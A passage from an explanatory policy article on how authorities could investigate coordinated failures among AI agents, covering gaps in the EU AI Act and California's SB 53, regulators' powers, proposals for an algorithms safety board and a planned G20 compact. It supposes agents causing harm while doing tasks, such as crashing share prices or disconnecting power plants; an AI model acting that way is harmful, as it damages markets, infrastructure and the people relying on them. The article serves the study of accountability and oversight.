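
The Commission's requests for information would also yield only part of the evidence, since the companies that used the agents hold many of the logs. National authorities can demand records about high-risk systems, and the Act lets them investigate jointly with one another and with the Commission when such systems pose a serious risk in several countries. However, those investigations also concern compliance, and an agent that buys copper would probably not count as high-risk.

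California's Office of Emergency Services would receive no report, because an expensive order is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law does not expressly authorize the office to collect logs from several developers and compare them. If somebody sued, a court could order the companies to produce evidence, but only evidence relevant to that dispute, and often under seal.

Investigators have stronger powers when the harm occurs in a regulated industry. If AI agents caused a crash in US share prices, the SEC and CFTC could demand records from the trading firms, as they did in 2010. If agents disconnected power plants, FERC could question the owners. In either case, the regulators would find it harder to investigate the developer of a model the firms all used, because they don't routinely supervise AI developers. They might have to subpoena the developer as a witness.

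None of these laws clearly authorizes one body to compel records from several AI developers after a single event, pool them and publish a shared explanation. A determined authority could assemble much of the evidence by combining its powers with those of other authorities, as the Iberian panel did. That took the panel five months, even though regulators in that industry already knew every large plant and its owner. A similar delay in an AI investigation could mean losing evidence, because developers may delete logs after 30 days.

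### Proposals for an investigation board

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modelled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. The transport board is independent of the regulator whose rules it may criticise. It can issue subpoenas, and it lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff but keeps them out of the analysis. It can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the US transport secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, urged the government in 2024 to build its own capacity to monitor and investigate AI incidents.

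A board that investigates coordinated failures among AI agents would need some powers that air-crash investigators seldom use. Within days of a failure, it would have to order companies to preserve their logs, before anyone knew which logs mattered. The order would have to cover model developers, suppliers of tools and data, and the owners of agents that behaved normally, who would have no incident to report.

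Such a board would face the objections that the Iberian companies raised, and some new ones. A model's instructions and training methods are trade secrets, and logs contain customers' private data. Developers could reasonably ask that investigators examine this material on secure premises and publish only what they need to explain the failure. Independent experts would also be hard to find, because many of the people who understand these systems best work for the companies under investigation or their competitors, as members of the Cyber Safety Review Board did.

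Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. The compact is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet oblige any company to disclose anything. If governments agree on it, investigators would gain most from common rules on which records companies must keep and when an authority in one country may share them with another.
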